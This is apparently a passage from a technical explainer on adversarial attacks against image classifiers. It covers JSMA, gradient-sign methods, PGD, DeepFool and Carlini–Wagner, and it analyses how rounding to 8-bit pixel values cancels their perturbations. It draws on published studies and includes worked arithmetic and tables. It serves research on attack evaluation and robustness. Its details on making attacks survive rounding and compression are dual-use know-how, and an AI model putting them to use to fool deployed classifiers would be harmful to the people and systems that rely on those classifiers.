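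A program that scored a billion pairs a second would need 36 seconds for each round. An attack of 200 rounds, enough to change 400 pixel values, would take two hours for one image and one target, and Carlini and Wagner tested on 1,000 images. Storing all the scores at once, at four bytes each, would take 144 gigabytes of memory. The maximal form multiplies the work by the number of classes, 1,000 on ImageNet.

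Papernot and colleagues saw no reason for their method to do worse on larger networks. But Carlini and Wagner concluded that the attack was impossible to run on ImageNet because of its "inherent significant computational cost". They add that dropping the pair search makes the success rate fall dramatically.

Checking every pair of pixels takes a lot of computation, but the algebra of the score allows shortcuts. With softmax outputs, the best pair is the two pixels with the largest target derivatives, which can be found with one gradient computation and one pass through the list.

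With logits, an exact search can skip many pairs. A pixel cannot belong to the best pair if two other pixels each have a larger target derivative and a lower sum of derivatives for the other classes, because swapping it for one of those two would raise the score. The attack can discard all such pixels before pairing. How many remain depends on the image and the network, but it could be a small fraction of the total.

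### Conflicting results on ImageNet

Carlini and Wagner list JSMA's success rate on ImageNet as 0%, for both the logit and the softmax form, but they did not measure it. They explain that they could not run the full attack on images that large, so they reported it as always failing. The 0% shows that their version of the attack was impractical, but does not measure how often it would have worked. It therefore does not conflict with the 96% that Bu and colleagues report, both before and after rounding.

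Their version was the CleverHans implementation with slight changes that made it 50 times faster. Bu and colleagues say they used the attack authors' official implementations with default settings. For JSMA, that could again mean CleverHans, perhaps in a later release, or different code.

Bu and colleagues also attacked only 100 images, a tenth as many, and used VGG19 instead of Inception v3. VGG19 normally takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, which gives about 1.1 × 10¹⁰ pairs, less than a third of the number for Inception v3. Searching 11 billion pairs every round would still be slow. It seems more likely that their code avoided this search by using softmax outputs, scoring pixels one at a time or taking some other shortcut. If it did score single logits, the 96% would be hard to reconcile with the sharp drop that Carlini and Wagner describe.

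The 96% success rate is good evidence that some form of JSMA can fool an ImageNet classifier, but it does not show how many pixels the attack had to change. Rounding caused no loss, as one would expect from an attack whose default step sets every changed pixel to an extreme value, regardless of how the code picked the pixels.

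## Gradient attacks with continuous pixel values

JSMA chooses pixels using real-valued derivatives, but its results stay on the pixel grid because its standard step goes all the way to 0 or 255. Most other gradient attacks leave the grid because their steps aren't restricted to values on it. Using gradients doesn't itself cause this, since a gradient gives only the direction to move each pixel value and how much the loss responds.

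### Steps along the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method takes a single step, using the gradient of the loss for the correct label:

new value = old value + ε × (sign of the derivative)

Adding the step raises the loss, so the network becomes less likely to return the correct label. The targeted form uses the loss for the target label and subtracts the step.

On the 0–1 scale, the new values lie on the grid only if 255ε is a whole number. A budget of 8/255 meets this condition, but the common MNIST budget of 0.3 does not. Rounding 8/255 to 0.031 also breaks it, since 0.031 is about 7.9 grid steps. If the network's inputs run from −1 to 1, a grid step is 2/255, and ε must be a multiple of that. Bonnet and colleagues avoid these conversions by measuring ε on the stored 0–255 scale, where it must be an integer. Clipping keeps values on the grid because 0 and 255 are both grid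 points.

Goodfellow and colleagues used ε = 0.25 on MNIST, which is 63.75 steps of 1/255. A simple linear classifier mislabelled 99.9% of the attacked images, and a maxout neural network mislabelled 89.4%. An ε of 64/255 would have given valid images and differs from 0.25 by only 0.001, so the fractional step gave the attack practically no advantage.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaced the single step with a series of small ones. Each round of their basic iterative method does the following:

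1. Compute the gradient at the current image.
2. Add α times its sign to the pixel values.
3. Clip each value so that it stays within ε of the original and between 0 and 255.

The attack used integer pixel values and a step size α of 1. The number of rounds was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 10 rounds for a budget of 8. Pixel values stay integers throughout because the step size and clipping limits are integers. A pixel value can rise in one round and fall in the next, so it can finish on any integer within the budget, not just at the ends of the allowed range.

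Kurakin and colleagues tested these methods on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with Inception v3 and budgets from 2 to 128 steps. The single-step method halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest budgets, but improved little as the budget rose to 32. The iterative method caused more errors than the single-step method at budgets below 48. A targeted version, which aims for the class the network assigns the lowest probability, caused errors on most images even at fairly small budgets, so whole-number steps were enough for a strong attack.

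Carlini and Wagner's formula for the iterative method clips each step instead of the accumulated change, so taken literally it would not enforce the budget. In their tests they used steps of 1/256 on the 0–1 scale, or 0.996 of a grid step. Ten steps in the same direction move a value by 9.96 grid steps, which rounds to 10. The error stays below half a grid step for up to 127 such steps, so in practice the method stays on the grid.

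### Projected gradient descent

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) used nearly the same procedure as the basic iterative method and called it projected gradient descent (PGD). Projection moves a point that has left the allowed region back to the nearest point inside it. For an L∞ budget, this is the same as clipping. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) therefore describes the basic iterative method as equivalent to the L∞ version of PGD.

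The main difference is that Mądry and colleagues start from a random point within the budget, and can repeat the attack from several such points. They ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images and found that the final losses were very close. They took this as evidence that other attacks relying on the loss gradient would not do much better.

The random start can take the attack off the integer grid even when its steps are whole numbers. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a budget of 8 and steps of 2. Suppose a pixel value of 100 starts at 102.37. Two upward steps take it to 106.37, and a third would take it to 108.37, which the attack clips to 108. The value then stays on the grid because later steps change it by 2. A value that never reaches a limit keeps its fractional part. Drawing the starting values from the integers would avoid this without changing the budget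 or the step size.

The problem with their MNIST settings was the step size. The budget was again 0.3, but a step of 0.01 is 2.55 grid steps, so the attack would leave the grid even if it started from whole-number pixel values.

The L2 version of PGD uses the size of each derivative as well as its sign. In Bonnet and colleagues' description, the attack divides the gradient by its Euclidean length, multiplies it by α and moves the image by the result. If the total perturbation then exceeds the budget, the attack shrinks all of it by the same factor. Both operations usually produce fractional pixel values. In an image the size of Inception v3's input, an update with a length of 5 grid steps changes a typical pixel value by only about 0.01 grid steps.

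DDN, which can round at every iteration, controls the perturbation's length more directly. After each gradient step, it rescales the perturbation to a chosen length. It then reduces that length by a fixed percentage if the image fools the network and increases it if not. Without rounding, the rescaling moves pixel values off the grid, as it does in PGD.

### DeepFool

DeepFool tries to find the shortest perturbation that changes the label, without a fixed budget. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, began with a linear classifier that has two classes. Its score is f(x) = w·x + b, where w is a list of weights, and the sign of the score determines the label. The boundary between the classes is flat, so the shortest way to reach it is to move at right angles to it. The perturbation that does this is

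−f(x) × w / ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖ is the Euclidean length of w. Suppose the score is −9 and the weights are (2, −1, 1, −3), measured per grid step. The squared length of the weights is 4 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 15, so the perturbation is 9/15 of the weights, or (1.2, −0.6, 0.6, −1.8). It raises the score by exactly 9, which brings the image to the boundary.

DeepFool works in rounds because a neural network's decision boundaries are curved. In each round, it uses gradients to approximate the network with a linear classifier, estimates the image's distance to the boundary with every other class, and moves the image to the nearest one. It stops when the predicted label changes. Because the resulting image often lies almost exactly on the boundary, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to push the image across. Their algorithm doesn't clip pixel values, so they can go below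 0 or above 255.

DeepFool also has an L∞ version, which moves every pixel value by the same amount in the direction of its derivative's sign. The fast gradient sign method does the same, but its user chooses the amount in advance. DeepFool calculates the amount by dividing the remaining gap in the score by the sum of the absolute derivatives. In the example this is 9/7, or about 1.29 grid steps, so the attack leaves the grid even though its direction depends only on the derivatives' signs.

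The table applies one step of each attack to the pixel values (100, 150, 30, 200), with (2, −1, 1, −3) as the gradient.

| Attack | Change, in grid steps | New pixel values |
|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign, ε = 4 | (4, −4, 4, −4) | (104, 146, 34, 196) |
| Basic iterative, α = 1 | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (101, 149, 31, 199) |
| PGD under L2, α = 2 | (1.03, −0.52, 0.52, −1.55) | (101.03, 149.48, 30.52, 198.45) |
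| DeepFool under L2 | (1.2, −0.6, 0.6, −1.8) | (101.2, 149.4, 30.6, 198.2) |
| DeepFool under L∞ | (1.29, −1.29, 1.29, −1.29) | (101.29, 148.71, 31.29, 198.71) |

Continuous pixel values allow very small perturbations. On GoogLeNet, the average L2 length of DeepFool's perturbations was 0.19% of the image's, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison favours DeepFool because it is based on L2 distance, which DeepFool minimises, and because the sign method used a single ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of images, even for images that needed only a small change.

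### Carlini and Wagner's L2 attack

Carlini and Wagner wanted the smallest perturbation that produces a chosen label. Requiring a particular label is awkward for gradient methods, because the label stays the same until the image crosses a boundary and then changes abruptly. They replaced the requirement with a function f that is zero or less when the network returns the target label and positive otherwise. The attack then minimises

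(L2 distance)² + c × f(altered image)

where c is a positive constant that sets the balance between a small change and a successful one.

Carlini and Wagner compared seven choices for the loss term f and chose the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit, or zero if the target's logit is higher. If the target's logit is 4 and the highest of the others is 7, f is 3. Once the target's logit is the highest, f stops falling and the attack can focus on reducing the distance from the original image.

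Earlier attacks had mostly used cross-entropy, the usual training loss. On MNIST with random targets, attacks using either function always succeeded, but the average L2 distance was 4.35 with cross-entropy and 3.47 with the logit gap. Carlini and Wagner attribute the larger distance to changes in the size of the cross-entropy gradient, which was about a millionth near the original image and about a half near the closest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the attack is therefore far too large later on.

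**Keeping pixel values in range.** The altered values must stay between 0 and 1. Clipping after every step can interfere with optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective can leave a value stranded above 1, where its derivative is zero and gives no reason to come back. Carlini and Wagner instead write each pixel value as

½ × (tanh(w) + 1)

and optimise w, which can be any real number. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. For example, w = 0 gives a stored value of 127.5, and w = 1 gives about 224.6.

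This substitution keeps pixel values within the allowed range but does not restrict them to the grid. Because tanh reaches −1 and 1 only in the limit, Carlini and Wagner scale by slightly more than ½ to avoid a division by zero at the two ends of the range. The substitution contributed less to the attack's strength than the choice of f. With the logit gap and random targets, the substitution gave an average distance of 3.47, while clipping after every step gave 3.41.

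**Choosing the constant.** If c is too small, the attack barely changes the image and fails. If c is too large, it succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. On MNIST, it rarely succeeded when c was below 0.1 and always did when c was above 1. Carlini and Wagner use a binary search to find the smallest c that works. In 70% of cases, the resulting distance from the original image was within 5% of the best they found, and in 98% it was within 30%.

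The search takes a lot of computation. In the tests of the seven functions, they tried 20 values of c for each attack and ran Adam, an optimiser that adapts its step sizes, for 10,000 steps per value, or 200,000 steps per attack. Adam usually got close to its final result within the first 1,000 steps of each run. They also describe restarting from random points near the original image to avoid getting stuck on a poor solution.

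The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target's logit should lead the others, by letting the function f fall to −κ instead of stopping at zero. With κ = 5, a target that leads by 0.8 gives f = −0.8, and the attack can still lower f by widening the lead to 5. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results, which leaves the image just past the decision boundary. Larger values made adversarial examples more likely to fool a second network. Nearly all fooled an undefended network at κ = 20, while a distilled network required κ = 40.

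A larger κ should also help an attack survive rounding, but it would make the perturbation larger. When rounding undid an attack, Carlini and Wagner repaired it with a greedy search that changed one pixel value at a time, rather than by increasing κ.

### The L∞ and L0 versions

For L∞, penalising only the largest change made the optimiser swing between two pixel values. Carlini and Wagner therefore replace the distance with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold, which they lower by 10% whenever all the changes are below it.

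This version does only slightly better than the iterative sign method on small images, and it is about ten times slower. With random targets, its average L∞ distance was 0.16 versus 0.19 for the sign method on MNIST, and 0.013 versus 0.014 on CIFAR-10. Its lead was larger on ImageNet with random targets, at 0.006 versus 0.01. With the easiest target on CIFAR-10, the sign method did better, at 0.0078 versus 0.0092. Each of the sign method's steps was almost exactly one grid step, so the restriction had little effect on it in these tests.

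Carlini and Wagner's average distortions do not support their claim that they could give an ImageNet image any desired label by flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit changes a pixel by 0.0039, but their attacks needed average changes of 0.006 for random targets and 0.01 for the least likely targets. Only their untargeted attacks, which averaged 0.004, come close.

The L0 distance is a count, so it has no useful gradient. Their L0 attack instead finds the pixels it can do without, by solving the L2 problem repeatedly:

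1. Run the L2 attack, changing only pixels that are still free. At first, every pixel is free.
2. For each free pixel, multiply its change by the corresponding derivative of f, to estimate how much that change helped.
3. Restore the least useful pixel to its original value and freeze it.
4. Repeat until the L2 attack fails, and keep the last success.

Suppose three greyscale pixels have changed by 0.3, 0.5 and 0.02, and each unit of change reduces f by 4, 2 and 6. Their contributions are 1.2, 1.0 and 0.12, so the attack freezes the third pixel, although f is most sensitive to it. Freezing the pixel with the smallest change, without considering the derivative, led to 1.5 times as many changed pixels in the final result. (The printed formula selects the smallest product of change and gradient. Since useful changes have negative products, this would freeze the most useful pixel if taken literally,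 but the accompanying explanation makes the intention clear.)

Each run of the L2 attack starts from the previous solution, which saves many steps. The constant c starts very low and doubles until the attack succeeds. The remaining free pixels can take any value between 0 and 1, so this version also needs rounding.

### Comparison with the saliency map attack

Carlini and Wagner compared their L0 attack with JSMA on the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10. The table shows the average number of pixels changed. For each image, the "easiest" wrong label is the one that needed the fewest changes, and the "hardest" is the one that needed the most.

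| Attack | MNIST, easiest | MNIST, random | MNIST, hardest | CIFAR-10, easiest | CIFAR-10, random | CIFAR-10, hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L0 | 8.5 | 16 | 33 | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| JSMA, logits | 20 | 56 | 180 | 20 | 58 | 150 |
| JSMA, softmax | 17 | 45 | 100 | 25 | 110 | 240 |

Every attack succeeded on 100% of images, except the logit form of JSMA, which succeeded on 98% with the hardest MNIST targets. Carlini and Wagner calculated their own attacks' success rates after discretisation, and JSMA's extreme values need no rounding, so invalid images do not explain the L0 attack's lead. The results date from 2016, and the CIFAR-10 network was only 80% accurate when the best networks of the time reached 95%. The fifth or so of images that it mislabelled before any attack need no change for the easiest target, which lowers the averages for that target.

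On the same networks and images, the complete L0 attack needs between about a sixth and a half as many changes as the better form of JSMA. The attacks differ in at least three ways, so this comparison does not show that continuous values are the reason.

One difference between JSMA and the L0 attack is how they choose pixels. JSMA starts with an empty set and only adds pixels, while the L0 attack starts with every pixel and removes those that don't need to change. The two rows for JSMA give some idea of how much selection matters. Both forms use the same extreme values and differ only in how they score pixels, but with random targets on CIFAR-10 the softmax form changes 110 pixels, nearly twice the logit form's 58.

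Another difference is that the L0 attack can brighten or darken a pixel by any amount and revise that amount in later rounds, whereas the form of JSMA that Carlini and Wagner describe only raises pixel values. On MNIST, JSMA therefore cannot erase part of a digit. But the ability to darken pixels cannot be the whole explanation. When Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black image, which neither attack could darken, their attack produced no recognisable digits, whereas JSMA had produced them in the original test.

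The L0 attack was also 2 to 10 times slower than Carlini and Wagner's optimised JSMA. Carlini and Wagner gave no exact times because they had parallelised only some of the attacks. With the same computing time, a version of JSMA could have tried larger groups of pixels or gone back to remove redundant ones.

Carlini and Wagner say they counted both whole pixels and separate colour channels when comparing the attacks on CIFAR-10, but they report one number for each attack without saying which count it is. If 13 means whole pixels, the attack may have changed up to 39 channel values, which is much closer to JSMA's 58. MNIST images have a single channel, so this ambiguity doesn't affect the MNIST figures.

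Carlini and Wagner's comparison omits two tests that could isolate the effect of continuous values. The first would restrict each pixel that the L0 attack selects to 0 or 255 and count how many more pixels the attack then needs. The second would optimise the values of the pixels that JSMA selects and count how many become unnecessary.

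## How rounding removes small perturbations

Most continuous attacks finish with fractional pixel values, and saving the result as an ordinary image file rounds them. Because the original image has whole-number values, rounding the altered image is equivalent to rounding the perturbation. If an attack raises a pixel value from 100 to 100.3, rounding to the nearest integer returns it to 100, but if the attack raises it to 100.7, it becomes 101. Changes of less than 0.5 in either direction disappear, and changes between 0.5 and 1.5 become changes of exactly 1.

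The fast gradient sign method changes every pixel value by the same amount, ε, so rounding removes either all of the changes or none of them. If ε is 0.4 grid steps, rounding restores the original image. If ε is 0.6 grid steps, rounding increases every change to a full step, and the perturbation's L2 length grows by two-thirds.

Bonnet and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18, an 18-layer ImageNet classifier, using 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 competition. After rounding, the attack had no effect for ε below 0.5. Any ε between 0.5 and 1 gave the same result as ε = 1, which fooled the network on almost every image. Rounding forced the attack to change pixel values by a full step when a smaller change might have been enough, but it didn't protect ResNet-18.

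### Perturbations in a random direction

Attacks based on L2 distance change each pixel value by a different amount, so rounding removes some changes and enlarges others. To estimate the overall effect, Bonnet and colleagues treat the perturbation as a vector of length ρ that points in a random direction in n-dimensional space, where n is the number of pixel values. They ignore clipping at 0 and 255.

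Signal-processing textbooks often treat rounding as added noise. The rounding error lies between −½ and ½. If all errors in that range are equally likely, their mean square is 1/12. If they are also unrelated to the perturbation, the expected squared length after rounding is

ρ² + n/12

This formula, under which rounding always makes the perturbation longer, fails for small perturbations because the error then depends entirely on the change. For example, a change of 0.2 rounds to 0, so the error is −0.2 and the squared change after rounding is (0.2 − 0.2)² = 0.04 + 0.04 − 0.08 = 0. The formula leaves out terms like the −0.08 on the assumption that they average zero across the image, but for small changes they are all negative.

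A better calculation works out how many changes survive. Let σ be the root-mean-square (RMS) change per pixel value, which equals ρ/√n. When n is large, the individual changes in a random direction closely follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A pixel value ends at least ℓ steps from the original if its change before rounding was at least ℓ − ½ in either direction. The probability of this is

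P(ℓ) ≈ 2Φ(−(ℓ − ½)/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. (Bonnet and colleagues' printed approximation is 2Φ(√n·c/2), with c = (ℓ − ½)/ρ. This appears to be a slip, because it gives probabilities greater than 1. Their exact formula, which comes just before it, agrees with the version above.)

The expected mean square after rounding is then

P(1) + 3P(2) + 5P(3) + …

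The odd numbers add up to squares, so a value that ends two steps away contributes 1 + 3 = 4.

An image for Inception v3 has n = 268,203 pixel values. If the perturbation has an RMS change of 0.2 grid steps, its length is about 104 steps, or 0.41 on the 0–1 scale. A change must reach 0.5 steps, or 2.5 standard deviations, to survive rounding. For normally distributed changes, the probability of this is 2Φ(−2.5) ≈ 0.0124, so about 98.8% of the pixel values return to their original values and about 3,300 end one step away. A two-step change would need 7.5 standard deviations, which practically never happens. Rounding reduces the mean square from 0.04 to about 0.012 and the length from 104 steps to 58. The noise formula gives a mean square of 0.123, about ten times too high.

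The table repeats the calculation for other sizes. Its last column extends Bonnet and colleagues' analysis by estimating how much of the attack's effect survives rounding. The estimate assumes a linear class score and a perturbation proportional to the score's weights, which is the best choice under an L2 budget.

| RMS change before rounding | Values still changed | Mean square before | Mean square after | Noise formula | Score gain kept |
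|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00006% | 0.01 | 0.0000006 | 0.093 | 0.003% |
| 0.2 | 1.2% | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.123 | 18% |
| 0.3 | 9.6% | 0.09 | 0.096 | 0.173 | 66% |
| 0.5 | 32% | 0.25 | 0.325 | 0.333 | 99% |
| 1 | 62% | 1 | 1.083 | 1.083 | 100% |

At an RMS change of 0.1, rounding will usually restore the original image exactly, since on average fewer than one of the 268,203 values stays changed. According to Bonnet and colleagues, rounding shortens the perturbation when its mean square is below about 0.08, or an RMS change of a little under 0.3, and lengthens it above that. The noise formula is accurate once the RMS change reaches one step.

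Rounding removes a smaller share of the score gain than of the changes, because the largest changes, which survive rounding, also contribute the most to the gain. At 0.2, for example, 1.2% of the changes survive and account for 18% of the original gain.

Real attacks don't choose their directions at random, so these figures are only a guide. If an attack makes a few large changes and many tiny ones, more of its effect will survive than the bell curve suggests. A sign perturbation is the worst case. At an RMS change of 0.4, rounding removes all of it, whereas a perturbation in a random direction would keep about a fifth of its changes.

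### Attacks that stop at the decision boundary

Some attacks fail after rounding even though their perturbations are much larger than half a grid step. Bonnet and colleagues used the L2 version of projected gradient descent to attack ResNet-50R, a network trained on adversarial examples to resist them. In their examples, the rounded image of a street sign differed from the original by an RMS of 7.16 grid steps, and that of a baseball by 9.84. At that size, rounding barely affects the perturbation's length or its score gain. Yet the network classified both images correctly once they were saved as PNG files.

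The likely reason is that Bonnet and colleagues kept the smallest successful perturbation they found for each image. Such a perturbation leaves the image just past the boundary between two labels, where a very small change in the scores can restore the original label.

For a linear score, this change can be very small. If the weights have length ‖w‖, the best perturbation of length ρ raises the score by ρ‖w‖. Independent rounding errors typically move the score up or down by ‖w‖/√12, which is about 0.29/ρ times the attack's gain. For an Inception-sized image with an RMS change of one step, ρ is 518, so rounding typically shifts the score by 0.06% of that gain. An attack that overshot the boundary by 0.2% would almost always still work after rounding, while one that stopped exactly on the boundary would work about half the time.

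A targeted attack may fare worse, because if the target's score is nearly tied with those of several other classes, rounding can put any of them ahead.

Minimum-distance attacks are therefore vulnerable to rounding. They make the perturbation as small as possible, which means much of it may round to zero, and they leave almost no margin to absorb the loss. DeepFool's 2% overshoot would easily cover the 0.06% shift above, but not the loss at an RMS change of 0.3, where rounding removes about a third of the gain. Carlini and Wagner's attack has no deliberate margin when its confidence parameter κ is zero.

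The fast gradient sign method and its iterative form usually use their full perturbation budget, even when a smaller perturbation would change the label, so they often move the image well past the decision boundary.

### Twenty tools before and after rounding

Bu and colleagues measured these losses most broadly, in a 2019 preprint that later became a journal article. Users of the software packages DeepXplore, Foolbox and CleverHans had already asked on GitHub why their adversarial images stopped working once saved.

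Bu and colleagues began with the papers and code of their 35 methods. They judged 29 of them exposed to the problem, all except the basic iterative method and five others that took some account of rounding. Users could easily avoid it in only two of these, JSMA and a version of the iterative method with momentum, by choosing a suitable step size. Another 23 had no setting that would do this, because they added random noise or took their results directly from an optimiser or solver. The remaining four relied on other attacks, so their exposure depended on which attack they used. (The journal version reclassifies one verification method as discrete. It consequently gives 28 exposed methods in one passage, but still gives 29 elsewhere.)

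They then ran 20 publicly available tools and compared two rates for each:

- **Success rate:** the share of all test images for which the tool produced a real-valued array that fooled the network.
- **True success rate:** the share of all test images for which the attack still worked after conversion to whole-number pixel values.

They also report a "gap", the share of successes lost in the conversion. If a tool's success rate falls from 58% to 6%, a drop of 52 percentage points, its gap is about 90%.

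The table gives Bu and colleagues' results for eleven of the tools, all on ImageNet with default settings.

| Attack | Network | Success rate | True success rate | Successes lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic iterative method | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Iterative method with momentum | Inception v3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| JSMA | VGG19 | 96% | 96% | 0% |
| GenAttack | Inception v3 | 100% | 91% | 9% |
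| L-BFGS | Inception v3 | 100% | 77% | 23% |
| NES-PGD | Inception v3 | 100% | 53% | 47% |
| Boundary attack | VGG19 | 100% | 28% | 72% |
| DeepFool | ResNet-34 | 100% | 23% | 77% |
| Bandits | Inception v3 | 94% | 11% | 88% |
| Carlini–Wagner L2 | Inception v3 | 100% | 10% | 90% |
| ZOO | Inception v3 | 58% | 6% | 90% |

Five of these are black-box attacks. ZOO, NES-PGD and Bandits estimate gradients from the classifier's outputs, and GenAttack uses a genetic algorithm. The boundary attack needs only the predicted label. It starts from an image that is already misclassified and moves it towards the original in small steps, keeping it misclassified.

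Of the 20 tools, 14 lost some successes, and eight lost more than half. The six that lost none included DeepConcolic, a testing tool, but it had succeeded on only 2% of images before rounding.

The pattern fits the theory fairly well. The iterative methods and JSMA, which lost no successes to rounding, take steps that keep pixel values on or very near the grid. DeepFool, the boundary attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which lost most of their successes, search for a small perturbation that is barely enough to cause misclassification.

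Carlini and Wagner reported very high success rates for their attack after rounding, but their procedure includes the greedy repair search. The 10% in Bu and colleagues' ImageNet test shows how the attack performs without that search, because the version that includes it worked only on MNIST. Bu and colleagues had nevertheless listed the attack among the five methods that take account of rounding.

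Carlini and Wagner write that rounding slightly degrades the quality of an adversarial example, while Bu and colleagues call the problem far more serious than people had thought. Both can be right, because the damage may be slight when the attack checks and repairs its results but severe when users save the raw output and assume it still works.

### What changing the settings does

The simplest test used the fast gradient sign method on 10,000 MNIST images. With the usual ε of 0.3, the success rate was 98.61% before rounding and 98.58% after it, a difference of three images. When Bu and colleagues changed ε to 76/255, rounding no longer affected the success rate, so the reported rate was accurate, but it was slightly lower, at 98.55%. Rounding had little effect in this test because it shifts a pixel by at most half a grid step, and the maximum perturbation was about 76 steps.

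Switching on Foolbox's default binary search raised the share of successful attacks that failed after rounding from 0% to 90%, for both the basic iterative method and its momentum version.

The search moves pixel values off the grid. It also removes the margin that the attack had built up, because it is designed to bring the image as close to the boundary as possible.

When Bu and colleagues restored a margin by raising κ in the Carlini–Wagner L2 attack, the true success rate rose from 10% to 99%, and then to 100% at a still higher setting. The next table shows these results alongside their tests of the boundary attack. The last column gives RMS changes converted from their mean square errors, assuming the errors are on the 0–1 scale, as they are for at least one other attack in the preprint.

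| Attack and setting | True success rate | RMS change, in grid steps |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner L2, default κ | 10% | 0.31 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, higher κ | 99% | 0.62 |
| Carlini–Wagner L2, highest κ | 100% | 0.91 |
| Boundary attack, 5,000 rounds | 28% | 1.1 |
| Boundary attack, 1,000 rounds | 51% | 4.8 |
| Boundary attack, 1,000 rounds, fixed step size | 62% | 32 |

Doubling the perturbation in the Carlini–Wagner attack recovered nearly all the lost successes, with the RMS change still well below one grid step. This roughly matches the theory, in which rounding removes a large part of the score gain at an RMS change of 0.31 but almost none at 0.62. The higher κ also gives the attack some margin. The 90% loss therefore results more from choosing κ = 0 than from any inability of continuous attacks to produce valid images.

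Rounding can undo the boundary attack even when the perturbation is much larger. Stopping the attack after 1,000 iterations leaves the image further from the original but still close to the decision boundary. With an RMS change of nearly five steps, the attack survived rounding 51% of the time, about what one would expect if rounding errors were equally likely to help or hurt. Even at 32 steps, more than a third of the images did not survive rounding.

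Bu and colleagues saw the same thing when they ran the Carlini–Wagner attack on MNIST without the repair search. The average RMS change was about 17 steps, yet only 22.89% of the results survived rounding. When they started the constant c at 1 instead of 0.001 and cut the binary search for it from nine rounds to three, the true success rate rose to 60%, although the average perturbation size barely changed. The coarser search probably left more images slightly past the boundary, and on MNIST a very small margin may be enough to survive rounding.

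DeepFool's results are harder to explain. Users can set how far the perturbation overshoots the decision boundary, but raising the multiplier from 1.02 to 2 increased the true success rate only from 23% to 24%, while the mean square error rose 2.7 times.

Doubling the perturbation should have been enough if the narrow margin were the only problem, but it may not help when the perturbation is very small. Suppose an image needs an RMS change of 0.1 steps to reach the boundary. Doubling the change to 0.2 steps doubles the score gain, but rounding leaves only 18% of that gain, or about 35% of what the attack needs. It is unclear whether DeepFool's perturbations were that small. If the reported average was measured on the 0–1 scale, it equals 1.2 steps, which is too large for this explanation. If the tool measured it after dividing the inputs by their standard deviation, as is common with ResNet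 models, it equals about 0.3 steps. A few images with large perturbations could also have raised the average.

The black-box attacks gained little from new settings. ZOO has the same κ parameter as the Carlini–Wagner attack, but it found no adversarial examples at κ = 15 or κ = 30. For NES-PGD, a fixed step of 1/255 and a smaller budget raised the true success rate from 53% to 73%, but they also raised the average number of queries from 12,470 to 214,552 and lowered the success rate before rounding from 100% to 74%. Similar changes made no difference to Bandits and lowered GenAttack's true success rate from 91% to 46%, perhaps partly because the budget also fell, from 12.75 grid steps to 10.

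Of the nine attacks that had no simple fix, only the Carlini–Wagner attack, the boundary attack and NES-PGD improved clearly. Each improvement required a larger perturbation or many more queries.

### Limits of the measurements

The ImageNet tests used one image from each of 100 classes. Sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 5% to 17% for the Carlini–Wagner attack's 10% success rate, and 16% to 32% for DeepFool's 23%. This error is far too small to explain a fall from 100%, but it makes the ranking of the worst-affected attacks unreliable. Some of the MNIST tests used as few as 20 images.

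The tools also ran on different networks, because Bu and colleagues used the model that came with each tool, or a common one if there was none. They made the attacks targeted where the tool allowed it and untargeted otherwise. They acknowledge that comparisons between tools may be unfair, and say they aimed to study each tool by itself. The default settings favour small perturbations, since the attacks' developers chose those settings before anyone was measuring losses from rounding.

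It isn't entirely clear how the tools rounded their results. The journal article says the default is to round down. But in the preprint's tuning tests, the maximum rounding error was about 0.5 for most settings, which is what rounding to the nearest integer produces. Rounding down can produce errors of almost 1. Since Bu and colleagues relied on each tool's own conversion code, the rule may have varied between tools.

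If pixel values were rounded down, 99.9 would become 99. Small increases would disappear, but small decreases would grow to a full step, so the calculation for random directions would no longer apply.

Inception v3, VGG19 and ResNet-34 are also old networks, all from 2014 or 2015, so the measurements are mainly of historical interest. Rounding works the same way for any network that reads 8-bit images, but the size of the perturbation needed to fool the network varies. Bonnet and colleagues found that ResNet-50R required much larger changes than the ordinary ResNet-50. Against a network like that, rounding removes little of the perturbation, and an attack fails mainly if it stops too close to the decision boundary.

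### Later evidence

Rounding also weakens transfer attacks, in which the attacker creates adversarial images on one network, saves them and uses them against another. *DMS*, the 2024 study of stored adversarial images, reports that these attacks perform markedly worse when the saved file cannot hold fractional values. Its experiments cover two datasets, ten models and fourteen attacks, and compare rounding to the nearest integer with dropping the fraction and with always rounding up.

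Rounding also weakens attacks outside image classification. Many malware detectors represent a program as a list of features, each either present (1) or absent (0). *Evaluating the robustness of adversarial defenses in malware detection systems* (2025) tests continuous attacks whose results are rounded to those two values. How much rounding weakens an attack depends on the rounding rule. For example, random rounding worked poorly with an attack that tries to change as few features as possible. Two allowed values form a far coarser grid than 8-bit pixel values, so these results don't show how often rounding makes an image attack fail.

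A perturbation that survives rounding may still fail when a website compresses the image. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (2025) tested black-box attacks designed to make a classifier label pictures of cats as dogs. Very few of the images made by SimBA, which tests small changes in one direction at a time, still fooled the classifier after JPEG compression. The test measured the combined effect of all the steps of JPEG encoding, so it cannot show how many of those images would have failed after rounding alone.

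Larger perturbations are harder to remove. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) attacks detectors that try to tell generated images from real ones. The perturbation budgets were 2, 4, 6 and 8, evidently in grid steps, so even the smallest was four times the half-step threshold. Mild JPEG compression (quality 90) made the detectors only slightly more accurate on the attacked images.

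## Rounding methods that keep an image adversarial

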